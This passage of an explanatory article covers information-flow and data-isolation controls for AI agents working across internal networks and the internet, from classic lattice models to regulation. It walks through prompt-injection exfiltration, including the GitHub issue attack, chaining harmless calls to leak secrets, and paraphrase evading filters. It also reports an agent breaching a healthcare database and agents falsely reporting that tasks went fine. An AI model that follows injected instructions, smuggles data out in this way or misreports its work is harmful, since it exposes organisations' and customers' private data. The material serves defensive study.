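# Information-flow and data-isolation policies for AI agents working between an internal network and the internet

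## What is a dual-zone network, and what changes when an AI agent works in it?

Information-flow and data-isolation policies are rules about where data may go after a program has read it and which networks that program may reach. Banks, ministries and hospitals have applied such rules to staff and ordinary software for decades. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading the results. Agents make the rules harder to enforce because much office work requires both private records and the public internet in the same task, and the agent may send some of those records to the internet. Security engineers call it exfiltration when data reaches a recipient who has no right to it, whether through an attack or by mistake.

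The usual setting is a dual-zone network, which has an internal zone and an outside zone with controlled passage between them. The internal zone holds the organisation's data, in systems such as customer databases, file stores and accounting systems. The outside zone is the public internet, including suppliers' websites and search engines. Cloud services that the organisation rents are hard to assign to either zone, and much recent regulation is about them.

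### What stands between the zones

A firewall at the boundary accepts or drops traffic according to its source, its destination and its port, the number that identifies the service a message is for. Behind the firewall there is often a proxy, a server that makes web requests for internal machines so that they never connect to outside servers directly. Many organisations also allow connections only to a list of approved destinations. A member of staff may have to approve each transfer of files or bulk data.

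Traffic that leaves the internal zone is called egress. Boundary controls allow or block it mainly based on its destination and sender. Some products also scan the content for card numbers or marked documents, but few boundary controls check what the sender has recently read. This omission did little harm when the sender was a program with one fixed job, such as payroll.

### Separation by regulation: Japan and South Korea

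Some organisations choose this arrangement, while public authorities prescribe it for others. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) drew up an unusually detailed version for local governments after a 2015 data leak at the Japan Pension Service. The current text is 総務省's *地方公共団体における情報セキュリティポリシーに関するガイドライン* (2026), a security-policy guideline for local governments. The guideline is formally advisory, but the Local Autonomy Act requires every local government to adopt its own security policy.

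The guideline splits a town hall's systems into three parts. The innermost part handles work that uses the national identification number, such as social security and local tax. It has no general connection to the other two, and the municipality must restrict any unavoidable link to an outside system to specific addresses and a specific port. Staff cannot copy data from its terminals to a USB stick. The middle part sits on a closed government network, and the outer part faces the internet. Material from the outer part may enter the middle one in three forms: email reduced to plain text without attachments, the screen image of programs running on the internet side, or a file that has been checked for dangerous content or cleaned of it. The dual-zone description still fits if we treat each boundary as a separate pair of inside and outside.

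Most municipalities cut their working environment off from the internet in this way, which makes cloud services hard to use. In October 2024 the ministry therefore added a variant that lets machines on the middle network connect directly to specified cloud services, especially web conferencing, if the municipality adds safeguards and undergoes an external audit. The ministry's December 2025 AI guidebook bases its rules for AI tools on the confidentiality class of the data. Municipalities may put residents' personal records into a public cloud service only with access control and encryption, and only if the service is on the government's register of assessed providers. Even for less sensitive unpublished material, they may not use a service that they can join just by accepting standard terms, and the provider must keep what staff enter out of its training data. The ministry's template staff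 rules, issued with the guidebook, forbid employees from entering work information into AI tools they have installed privately on their own devices.

These rules fit a chatbot well, since a person decides each time what to paste into it. They settle which service may receive a document, but not whether that service may then search the open web while it has the document. The ministry's agenda for the 2026 revision includes data links between zones without removable media and the response to more capable AI, both for defence and for attack.

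South Korea has a blunter rule for finance. According to The Investor, a Korean business news site, financial firms have long had to keep internet-connected business networks physically separate from the internal systems that handle customer and transaction data. The firms call this a major obstacle to using generative AI. The law firm Shin & Kim explains in *금융회사 SaaS 이용 관련 망분리 규제 개선의 주요 내용과 시사점* (2026) that the rule conflicts with cloud software, which needs to exchange data between an outside server and a financial company's internal servers. Most AI tools are now cloud software.

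South Korea's Financial Services Commission has loosened the network separation rule in steps. Since 20 April 2026, firms that meet security conditions may use cloud software on internal networks for administrative and back-office work (*Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service*, 2026). In May, the commission announced a one-year exemption for AI, for which 49 large firms could apply (*Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation*, 2026). It covers only cyber defence, such as using advanced models to look for weaknesses in a firm's own systems. In September, the commission lowered the size thresholds, which made 75 firms eligible for a second round with 15 places (*Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies*, 2026). Firms that win a place must draw up internal controls to replace the separation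 they give up. The commission may later extend the exemption or lift the rule permanently. An agent that reads customer records and browses the web for a sales team currently falls outside the AI exemption.

Korean public bodies have also kept a separate work network under a National Intelligence Service policy, according to Digital Today's *KISA steps up support for public sector N2SF adoption*. Seulgi Son, a reporter at the same outlet, writes that after 19 years of uniform separation, the service is introducing a framework that grades work data as confidential, sensitive or open and sets controls by grade, partly so that staff can use generative AI on work networks. The framework's guidelines took full effect on 1 May, according to Kim (2026) in *Igloo Corporation Targets Public Security Market in the N2SF*.

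Both countries are moving from separating all data in the same way towards setting conditions that depend on the data. These conditions work only if somebody can tell which data a program is holding when it contacts an outside network, which is much harder with an agent than with a payroll program.

### How an agent works, step by step

The reason lies in how agents run. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the standard design, the agent loop:

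1. The software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next step. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's task, descriptions of the available tools and the history of the work so far.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, meaning one request to an outside function, such as reading a database or fetching a web page. The request names the tool and supplies its arguments.
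3. The software decides whether to carry out the request, and executes it. The model itself only writes text.
4. The software adds the result to the context, and the loop starts again.

A run is the whole sequence of calls and results in one task. If *c* is the context at some step, *a* the tool call that the model proposes and *r* the result, then in the basic version of the loop the next context is *c* followed by *a* and then *r*. So a customer record that the agent read at step two is still part of its input at step twenty.

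A tool call also moves information in both directions. Costa and colleagues formally model a tool as a function that takes the state of the world and some arguments, and returns a changed state and a result. When an agent fetches a web page to read it, the agent also sends whoever runs the website a message containing an address and perhaps search terms that the model composed.

Together, these two facts mean that the agent can carry information between the zones. Before each step, the software joins the entire history into one string of text. A row from an internal database can appear next to a paragraph from a public website in that string, and the basic loop doesn't mark the row as internal. (Information-flow control, the subject of much of what follows, adds such marks.) The model can use anything in the string when it writes its next web query.

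A clerk with two computers, one on each network, can also carry data between them. But the clerk knows that the customer list is confidential, retypes things slowly, and can be fired over a leak. An agent connected to both networks can move a page of figures across in a single call, and the firewall may treat that call as an ordinary request to a permitted site.

### The briefing example

The running example is an invented company that makes industrial pumps. An analyst there asks an agent to write a market briefing for the regional sales managers, covering how each product line did last quarter and what in the market might explain it. The agent can query the internal sales database, search the public web, fetch web pages and save a document to an internal folder.

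The agent's choice of what to look up depends on the sales figures. If orders from water utilities fell, it needs news about utility budgets; if the drop was confined to one country, it needs news about tariffs there. Costa and colleagues call such a task data dependent, because no single sequence of tool calls and final answer would solve it for every possible content of the database. The analyst could split the work between two agents, one for each zone, but somebody would still have to tell the web agent what to search for, and that message would derive from the sales data.

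The company's rules for the task are as follows.

| Material | May it go to the outside zone? |
|---|---|
| Customer names, individual orders, prices and discounts | Never |
| Unpublished quarterly totals, and anything the agent works out from them | Never |
| Figures from the last annual report | Yes, they are already public |
| General search terms, such as a pump category or a competitor's name | Yes, if they reveal nothing about the sales data |
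| The finished briefing | No, unless someone with the authority to do so releases a version |

Web text may come in freely, but the agent should treat it as information and never as instructions. The condition on search terms is the hardest to apply. A search for "submersible pump market" looks harmless, but a query that names a customer and the percentage by which its orders fell reveals two items from the top of the table.

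### How the data gets out

Prompt injection is the cause that has drawn the most attention from security researchers. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of recent emails on a project, one of which tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. In the briefing task, a trade-news page might contain white text on a white background telling the agent to include the names of the ten largest customers in the next web address it opens. The agent opens that address, and the attacker reads the names in the server log. Japan's rule that outside email must arrive as plain text gives little protection here, because it removes malicious attachments and code but leaves instructions written in ordinary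 text.

A mistake by the model can have the same result without an attacker. The pump maker's agent might put an exact sales figure into a search query because a specific query tends to return better pages. Costa and colleagues note that models misinterpret users' requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data they read is trustworthy. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security firm NormCyber, attributes this to a system that optimises for finishing the task and does not reliably grasp limits that an employee would take for granted. Cragg adds that the agent sometimes reports afterwards that everything went fine, so a company that relies on the agent's summary may never learn of the leak.

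The remaining cause is a user or a model that tries to get around the rule. An analyst who is about to join a competitor could ask the agent to disguise the customer list as a series of search terms. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model itself as the adversary. It assumes that the model knows every rule, can plan many steps ahead, and will divide a forbidden action into pieces that each look harmless. Its only assumption in the defender's favor is that the model cannot bypass or alter the component that checks its actions.

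Agents have already broken through boundaries during ordinary assignments. ITPro reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. The case came to light in September 2026, two months after a breach involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. It is hard to tell from the outside whether an agent in such a case sets out to evade a rule or merely treats the barrier as another obstacle.

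A control that examines the outgoing call and the data behind it can stop the customer list from leaving in all of these cases, without having to guess why the agent tried to send it. Better model training makes leaks rarer, but Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, compares relying on training alone to handling insider threats by hiring only nice people.

The causes do differ in which sources the control can rely on. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy, which excludes the case of the departing analyst. Wu and colleagues do not trust the model and rely only on the checking component. The pump maker has to decide whether to trust its analysts. If it does, an analyst's instruction can authorise the release of a figure. Otherwise, the authorisation has to come from a source the analyst cannot write to.

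## How does information-flow control differ from permission to make a call?

The pump maker's agent needs permission to query the sales database and search the web. An access-control system stores these permissions in a table and checks it each time the agent makes a call. Because both calls are allowed, the system also lets through a web search that contains a customer's name. The table has no rules for what happens to a customer record after the agent reads it.

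Access control determines whether an agent may read a record, while information-flow control determines where the record's content may go afterwards. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that access to a document need not include permission to send it.

Information-flow control is much older than AI agents. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) observed that most access-control mechanisms of the time checked immediate access to data but relied on programs being trustworthy about where it went afterwards. Denning also cited a proof that, in a general system of access rights, no algorithm can always decide whether a right will eventually leak to a given program. The lattice model restricts the system enough to make this question easy to answer.

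Denning concluded that a practical system needs both flow rules and permissions. At the pump maker, permissions keep the warehouse's agent out of the sales database. The analyst's agent has good reason to use that database, so flow rules control where it can send the data.

### Denning's lattice

Flow control starts by labelling every piece of data and every place that can hold data. Denning writes A → B when information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. If the only labels are public and internal, public → internal is allowed but internal → public is not.

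Programs mix data, so the model also needs a label for mixtures. The join of A and B, written A ⊕ B, is the least restrictive label to which both A and B may flow. A paragraph that draws on a public news story and an internal sales table gets the join of public and internal, which is internal. If a program computes a value from items labelled A₁ to Aₙ, it may write that value to a place labelled B only if

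A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

A set of labels with such an order and join forms a lattice. Denning also requires a finite number of labels and a lowest label that may flow everywhere. Most of these conditions follow from what it means for information to move. For instance, the join must be at least as restrictive as each label it combines. Otherwise, a program that may not copy a secret number *a* could obtain it by computing *a* + *b* with *b* set to zero.

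Permitted flows must also be transitive, meaning that if A → B and B → C, then A → C. A sequence of steps is therefore secure whenever each step is secure. This is the theory's main attraction for agents, because a checker that looks at one call at a time can still protect the entire run, which a table of permissions does not guarantee. The protection depends on labels that are correct and stay with the data, which is hard to arrange inside an agent that constantly rewrites what it reads.

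Labels can be sets of categories rather than levels on a single scale from public to secret. Denning gives the example of a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Data may flow only to a file whose label includes all of the data's categories, so medical data may not flow to a file labelled only "financial". A report that uses both medical and financial data may go only to a file whose label includes both.

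Some destinations for data have a fixed label, while others have a label that changes with their contents. The open web is always labeled public, so a checker has to block internal data from being sent there. The agent's context can hold data with any label, so when internal data enters it, the software raises the context's label and lets the work continue. If every label adjusted this way, the labels would protect nothing. Denning notes that an uncleared user could then gain clearance by opening a top-secret file.

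### Confidentiality and integrity

The best-known confidentiality rule came out of work for the US Air Force. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a series of reports on a mathematical model of a secure computer. In the model, subjects are programs acting for users, objects are files and other stores of data, and both have security levels. The rule has two parts:

- A subject may read an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's.
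- A subject may write to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's.

The restriction on reading is ordinary clearance. The restriction on writing, which the reports call the *-property (pronounced "star property"), guards against faulty or malicious programs that have clearance. Such a program could read a secret file, as it is permitted to, and copy the contents into an unclassified one. With both restrictions in force, information can only move upward in classification, whatever the program does.

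In a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) added a current level for each subject. A subject may read at or below its current level and write at or above it. The system then makes one comparison for each new access instead of checking every object the subject already has open. Bell also exempted trusted subjects from the *-property, provided somebody has shown they will not leak.

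Bell and LaPadula's rule does not stop bad data from spreading. A program working at the public level may write upward, so the rule would allow text from a stranger's website to overwrite the pump maker's price list. Biba's integrity rule, set out in the report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), reverses the restrictions. Each subject and object gets an integrity level, which reflects how much damage a corrupted version could do and how far the organisation trusts its source. In the strict version, a subject may read only objects at or above its own integrity level and write only to objects at or below it.

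Under these rules, untrusted data cannot reach a trusted object, even through a chain of subjects. To prove this, suppose a subject *s* moves data from object *o*₁ to object *o*₂ by reading the first and writing to the second. The read requires that *s* is no more trusted than *o*₁, and the write requires that *o*₂ is no more trusted than *s*. So *o*₂ is no more trusted than *o*₁, and the same holds along a path of any length.

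The strict rule would prevent an agent with trusted status from opening any public web page, but the report also describes looser versions. A low-water-mark rule would let the agent open the page but lower its integrity level to that of the page, so it could no longer change trusted records. Programs tend to lose access to files they need in this way, and the only remedy is to restart them. The ring policy, which is looser still, lets a program read anything and keep its level, provided the program itself checks what it reads. A language model that sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a web page does not meet that condition.

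*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies both classical rules to agents. Sensitive data cannot go to destinations that lack authority to receive it, and untrusted data cannot influence actions that need trustworthy inputs.

### Four labels for the briefing

An agent working between two zones needs labels for both confidentiality and trust. The simplest scheme marks data as public or internal and as trusted or untrusted, which gives four combinations for the briefing. Costa and colleagues treat a corporate database as confidential and trusted, and the public web as public and untrusted.

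| Label | Example | May it go into a web query? | May it influence a consequential action, such as sending a file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | Figures from the last annual report | Yes | Yes |
| Public, untrusted | A trade-news page | Yes | No |
| Internal, trusted | The sales database | No | Yes |
| Internal, untrusted | The draft briefing | No | No |

A flow is permitted only if it satisfies both the confidentiality and the integrity rules. Public data may flow to internal places, and trusted data may flow to untrusted places, but not the reverse. Data that is public and trusted can therefore go anywhere, while data that is internal and untrusted can go only to places with the same label. The sales database is internal and trusted, and the news page is public and untrusted, so data from either one may not flow to a place with the other's label.

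When the agent combines the company's figures with published news, the join takes the stricter half of each label, internal from the database and untrusted from the web. The draft briefing therefore gets the most restrictive of the four labels. It is internal because it may reveal sales figures, and untrusted because a sentence in it may have come from an attacker. The agent can save the draft only to a folder that accepts untrusted material, and any agent that later opens the folder takes on the same label.

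### Labels that list the readers

"Internal" is a coarse label, since colleagues on the same network often have no right to read each other's files. A finer label lists the people who may read the data. Information may then flow to a group only if every member is on the list, and the join of two labels lists only the people who appear on both.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with email. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered messages. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but has no authority to see them yet. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply written after the agent has read both gets the label

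{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Two people may read each email, but only Alex may read the reply, which draws on both. The agent may show the reply to Alex but may not send it to Marco on its own. A permission check would not prevent this leak, because Alex's agent is allowed to read both emails and to write to Marco.

If Priya had copied Marco in, her email would have three readers. The calculation would then be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, so the agent would be allowed to send the reply without asking.

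The method is overly cautious because the join depends on what the agent had read when it wrote a reply, regardless of what the reply contains. In the original case, the label {Alex} also stops the agent from replying to Priya about her own sales figures, because the agent has read Marco's email in the meantime. A message to Marco that said only "I'll get back to you next week" would get the same label.

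The same calculation also limits who may read the briefing inside the company. Suppose the analyst and 12 regional managers may read the quarterly totals, while the analyst and three people in finance may read the discount file. If none of the managers works in finance, only the analyst may read a briefing that draws on both. It cannot go to the managers it was meant for, even though it never leaves the internal zone.

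### Noninterference

Labels are a mechanism, and it helps to define separately what they should achieve. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave a definition that became standard, in which one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. SRI, the research institute where they worked, puts the same idea in terms of security domains, which fits a network with zones.

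To state this exactly, let *w* be any sequence of commands given to the system by all its users, and let purge(*w*) be the same sequence with every command from group *G* removed. Then *G* does not interfere with group *H* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

output(*w*, *u*) = output(purge(*w*), *u*).

In the briefing example, *G* might be the sales staff who enter orders in the database, and *H* everybody outside the company. Noninterference requires that outsiders see the same web traffic whether or not the staff entered last quarter's orders. The briefing fails this test by design, because the agent's searches depend on the sales figures. No labelling scheme can give the analyst both full noninterference and searches guided by those figures, so the company has to decide how much dependence it will accept.

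The definition is also limited because Goguen and Meseguer set aside the problem of someone deducing secrets from pieces of information they are allowed to see.

### Explicit and implicit flows

Information can leave without anyone copying it. Denning calls a flow explicit when a program directly transfers data, for instance by pasting a sales figure into a search query. A flow is implicit when secret data determines whether some action happens. For example, a program might run the instruction "if *a* = 0, set *b* to 0" when *b* starts at a nonzero value. Anyone who looks at *b* afterwards can tell whether *a* was zero, even if *b* is unchanged because the program never wrote to it.

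A system that updates labels only when a program writes something can therefore miss a leak. Denning shows this with a small program by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton. In it, *a* is a secret that is either true or false, and *b* and *c* both start as false and public.

1. If *a* is false, set *c* to true. The system marks *c* as secret when this happens, because *a* decided it.
2. If *c* is false, set *b* to true.

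If *a* is true, the program skips step 1, so *c* stays false and public, and step 2 sets *b* to true with a public label. If *a* is false, step 1 makes *c* true and secret, the program skips step 2, and *b* stays false and public. Either way, *b* ends up equal to the secret *a* but is still labeled public.

Agents often produce implicit flows. If the pump maker's agent searches for "municipal water budgets" only after orders from water utilities have fallen, the query contains no sales data, but an observer could learn something about sales from the fact that the agent sent it. One remedy is to give every outgoing call the label of everything the agent has read, since the decision to make the call may have depended on any of it. Denning describes a machine from the 1970s that labelled its output this way. The machine still missed cases like Fenton's, because a system cannot label a write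 that never happens. Similarly, a competitor who knew the agent's habits could learn something about sales from a week without searches.

Girrens and Wang avoid part of the difficulty by having the model write its complete plan, including any branches, before it uses any tool. A checker can then determine which actions depend on which data. But the model cannot revise the plan based on what the tools return.

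### Declassification and endorsement

Companies need a way to make exceptions to information-flow rules because they publish annual reports and answer customers' questions. Declassification is a deliberate, authorised release of data to readers whom its label would exclude. If the finance director approves one quarterly total for a press release, that total becomes public and the rest of the database stays internal. Endorsement is the corresponding decision for integrity. An employee who checks a tariff rate from a news site against the official schedule may mark the rate as trusted, and the agent may then rely on it.

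Each exception needs a rule for who or what can trigger it. Bell used trusted subjects, which are programs exempt from the *-property. Goguen and Meseguer thought it needlessly dangerous to let some programs run without restriction, and preferred to state precisely what each exceptional program may do and then prove that it does no more. Their objection is stronger when the exceptional program is a language model, because it is hard to prove anything about a model's behaviour.

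Robust declassification is a narrower condition that forbids untrusted data from triggering the release of confidential data. A news page that tells the agent to publish the customer list therefore cannot cause the list to become public. The condition connects the two halves of the label, confidentiality and integrity, because the decision to release data depends on the integrity of whatever prompted it.

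Microsoft's example policy for posting to a chat channel allows the post if everything in the agent's context is trusted. If the context contains untrusted data, the policy allows the post only when every member of the channel is already permitted to read the message. Otherwise, it requires a person's approval, and the request names the users who would gain access.

The policy stops a prompt injection from releasing data by itself. When the context is entirely trusted, however, the policy allows the post even if some channel members are not permitted readers, so it doesn't protect against a mistake by the model. The pump maker would also have to worry about the departing analyst, whose instructions count as trusted. Whether an agent that has read internal data can still do useful work outside depends largely on which releases are allowed and who approves them.

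### The high-water mark and the Chinese Wall

The oldest rule that resembles a dual-zone policy comes from a time-sharing computer of the 1960s. Weissman (1969), in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, describes how the system kept a running security history for each job, meaning one user's session. The history began at the lowest level with no special categories. Each time the job opened a file, the system updated the history as follows:

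- new level = the higher of the old level and the file's level
- new categories = the old categories together with the file's categories

A job that opened a confidential file in the category "crypto" and then a secret file in the category "sensitive" had the level secret and both categories. Any new file it created got that label automatically. Weissman called this the high-water mark, after the bathtub ring that shows how high the water has been. The mark never went down during a session, even if the user closed the secret file and opened only public ones afterward.

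ADEPT-50 used the mark to label new files, but Denning pointed out that a job with top-secret clearance could still write into an existing file with a lower label. A dual-zone version also has to compare the session's mark with the destination's label before each outgoing call. The agent's session would begin as public, become internal at the first query to the sales database, and have no access to the web from then on.

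*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised rules from finance for analysts who advise competing companies. The rules had the force of law in the United Kingdom. They group companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks or oil companies. A new analyst may open any company's files. After reading about Oil Company A, the analyst may still open the files of Bank A, but not those of Oil Company B. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the files of Oil Company A would be off limits instead. The restriction depends on what the analyst has already read, so a fixed list of permissions cannot express it.

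Limiting what each user can read is not enough to keep companies' information separate. Suppose one analyst has access to Oil Company A and Bank A, and another has access to Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies a note about Oil Company A into Bank A's files, the second can read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid users to write to one company's files while they can read unsanitised information about another company. Sanitised information, which is disguised so that nobody can tell which company it concerns, may circulate freely. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, found that this rule lets a user write to only one object, and only early on, and proposed a version that adds walls as information spreads.

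Researchers also disagreed about whether the policy needs its own theory. Brewer and Nash argued that Bell and LaPadula's model could express either the analyst's free choice or the compulsory limits, but not both at once. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, nevertheless enforced the policy with a lattice. On either view, the system must in practice remember what an agent has read.

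The pump maker could borrow the rule by treating the sales database and the open web as rivals in one conflict class. A session that had used one could not use the other. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many people as there are companies in its largest conflict class, so the pump maker would need at least two agents to use both. They also require the access history to be tracked by human user, since otherwise a user could reach both sides by running two programs. Taken literally, that would bar any analyst who had seen the sales figures from browsing the web. A company that tracks the history by session instead has to control what passes between sessions.

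Whether the high-water mark and the Chinese Wall give different results depends on the order of work. If the agent reads the trade news first and the sales database afterwards, a high-water mark permits it, because the session was still public when the agent sent its web requests. A Chinese Wall blocks the database, which also keeps any instructions hidden in the news pages away from the sales data. If the agent starts with the database, as the briefing requires, both rules block the web.

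## Why can a run leak data when every call in it was permitted?

The pump maker's agent can break the company's rules without making a forbidden call. Suppose Eastmere Water, an invented customer, cut its orders by 31% last quarter. The agent finds the drop in the database and looks for an explanation.

| Step | What the agent does | What a per-call check finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries the sales database for orders by customer | The agent may read this database: allowed |
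| 2 | Writes a working summary that mentions Eastmere's 31% drop | No tool call, so nothing to check |
| 3 | Searches the web for "Eastmere Water pump orders down 31% reason" | The agent may use this search engine: allowed |

The search engine's operator now holds a customer's name and an unpublished figure. The briefing needs both calls, so the company can't forbid either. The leak comes from combining them, because the agent carries what it read in step 1 into step 3.

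### A check without memory

A per-call check is a function that takes one call and returns "allow" or "deny". A run passes if the function allows every call in it. If the function allows database queries and web searches, it allows them in any order.

An agent that has read only trade news might search for "water utilities postponing pump orders" because the phrase appeared in an article. An agent that has just seen the company's own orders from water utilities collapse might run the same search. The two calls are identical, so a check that doesn't track what the agent has read must either block both, which stops ordinary research, or allow both, which leaks the unpublished trend.

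*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) uses the term "compositional authorization failure" for a run that violates the policy as a whole even though every action in it passes its local check. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents' tools, tests for the same pattern, for example when an agent reads sensitive data and then sends data out over the network. Even a cooperative agent may carry a sensitive value from one tool to another (*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, 2026).

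### What narrow permissions do achieve

Per-call checks still prevent a good deal of harm. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separated what a model requests from what the system carries out. The main experiment used 128 hand-written scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each, a small language model read material containing a malicious instruction and chose its next request. Hagverdiyev then submitted that exact request, from the same starting state, to services with different permissions. One accepted any action with a valid credential. The others accepted only the actions and resources the task needed, such as reading a report but not deleting it.

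The service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions under the broad permission, depending on the model. It carried out none under the task-scoped permissions, and it refused no request that the task allowed. The absence of harmful requests follows almost directly from the definitions, because Hagverdiyev counts a request as harmful only if it falls outside the task's scope, and the scoped services reject exactly those requests. The useful finding is that the protection holds after an injection has taken over the model, though it depends on a person having written the right scope for each task.

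The Eastmere search is within the briefing's scope, so a scoped check would allow it. Narrow permissions still limit what such a run can leak. If the agent is not permitted to open the discount file, no sequence of its calls can send that file's contents to the web.

### The GitHub case

A case from 2025 has the same structure, with an attacker added. GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the security firm's researchers used an issue to extract private data from a demonstration account:

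1. The attacker files an issue on the victim's public repository, with instructions addressed to any agent that reads it.
2. The victim asks an agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent reads the issue, follows the instructions and opens the victim's private repositories, which its credentials allow.
4. The agent proposes a change to the public repository and includes the private data in the text, where anyone can read it.

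The agent published the names of private projects, the account holder's plan to move to South America and their salary. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A user who did watch would have seen requests to read a repository and propose a change, which are normal for a coding agent.

GitHub could not have fixed this by patching the software that connects agents to its site, since every tool worked as intended. Invariant Labs suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. To enforce this rule, the checker has to record which repository the agent has already used. Microsoft uses labels to block the same attack. Reading the issue labels the agent's context untrusted, reading the private code labels it private, and an agent whose context has both labels may not post in public.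 This rule is less restrictive because the agent can still work across several public repositories, or several private ones.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the general pattern. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker can write
- a way to communicate with the outside

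An agent can leak data just by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click. Willison lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT. The vendors fixed most of them by blocking the specific channel used, but they cannot do this for customers who combine tools from different sources themselves. Willison advises those customers to avoid the combination altogether.

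The briefing agent needs the sales database, news pages and web searches, so it has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing the news pages would stop the injection but not the Eastmere search, because an agent with private data and a way to send it out can still leak it by mistake.

### Harmless pieces that add up

A patient user or model can get a secret past a filter on outgoing web searches, such as one that blocks customer names and exact figures, by splitting the secret across several searches. In an afternoon, the departing analyst could set up a code in which the agent picks each search from a list of 1,024 harmless phrases. Each choice can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. A twelve-letter name takes about 12 × log₂ 26 ≈ 56 bits, so six ordinary-looking searches can spell it out to someone who has the list and can see the queries.

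*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how readily agents carry out a forbidden task when an attacker spreads it over many steps. The benchmark has 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments, and just under a quarter of the tasks are privacy breaches. In tool chaining, the attack most relevant here, one model splits the malicious task into calls that each look harmless. A second model then asks the target agent to make the calls one at a time, rewording its requests when progress stalls. The benchmark also compares a single injected message with an injection spread over several steps.

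| Model behind the agent | Persuasion to do the whole task | Chain of benign calls | Single injected message | Injection over several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 46.2% | 95.9% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 81.9% | 93.1% |

The percentages are the share of attacks that fully succeeded. Claude 4.5 refused most direct persuasion and every injection but completed nearly three-quarters of the chained tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to safety training that teaches models to recognise a malicious request but not a series of innocent ones. They also tried adding safety reminders to the agent's instructions and screening the user's messages with a classifier. Neither defence tracked what data the agent was holding, and with either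 one in place, chaining still succeeded at least 46% of the time on every model. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more.

### Paraphrase, and facts the checker doesn't have

Rewording also gets data past a text filter, and agents reword constantly because summarising is part of their job. If an agent changes "down 31%" to "lost almost a third", a filter that looks for percentages won't catch it.

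Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, measured a simple filter of this kind. It searched outgoing text for sums of money, certain percentages and words such as "salary" or "pricing". Its alarms were correct 96% of the time, but it caught only about 40% of the violations. They built the filter for comparison and warn that commercial products do more. Their broader point is that a filter that reads only the text cannot detect a violation when the deciding fact is not in the text, and this applies to commercial products too.

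In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to send a new engineer everything in the onboarding folder. The folder holds three files with ordinary titles. One is a staffing plan that the personnel department put there and that only personnel staff and managers may see. Neither the file's name nor the folder shows this restriction, so an agent that sends all three files does what the user asked but breaks the company's policy.

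Wu and Gong built a benchmark, PhantomPolicy, from such situations. It has 60 cases in which the obvious action breaks a rule and 60 safe ones, all set in an invented company whose documents carry no visible markings. One group of cases closely resembles the briefing. The user asks the agent to read an overview that partners may see, read a confidential quarterly report, and email an outside partner a summary of both. Each read is allowed, and the summary is a normal request. The agent has both texts in its context but no record of who may read them.

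Wu and Gong ran five models and reviewed all 600 runs by hand. Each model broke the rule in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The instructions told the agents to be fast and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the number of violations. When they added the company's general rules to the instructions, violations fell from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. The effect varied widely, from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The models now had the rules but still had to guess which documents and people the rules covered.

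A checker outside the model did better once it had those facts. Wu and Gong's Sentinel lists the documents the agent has read in a session and, when the agent tries to send something, compares each document's permitted audience with the recipient. In the quarterly-report case, it allows both reads and blocks the email. It classified 93% of runs correctly, against 69% for the text filter, but missed 37 of the 304 violations, mostly because its rules did not cover unusual situations. It also had a complete and accurate register of the invented company's people and files, which few real companies have.

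### Leaks in ordinary work

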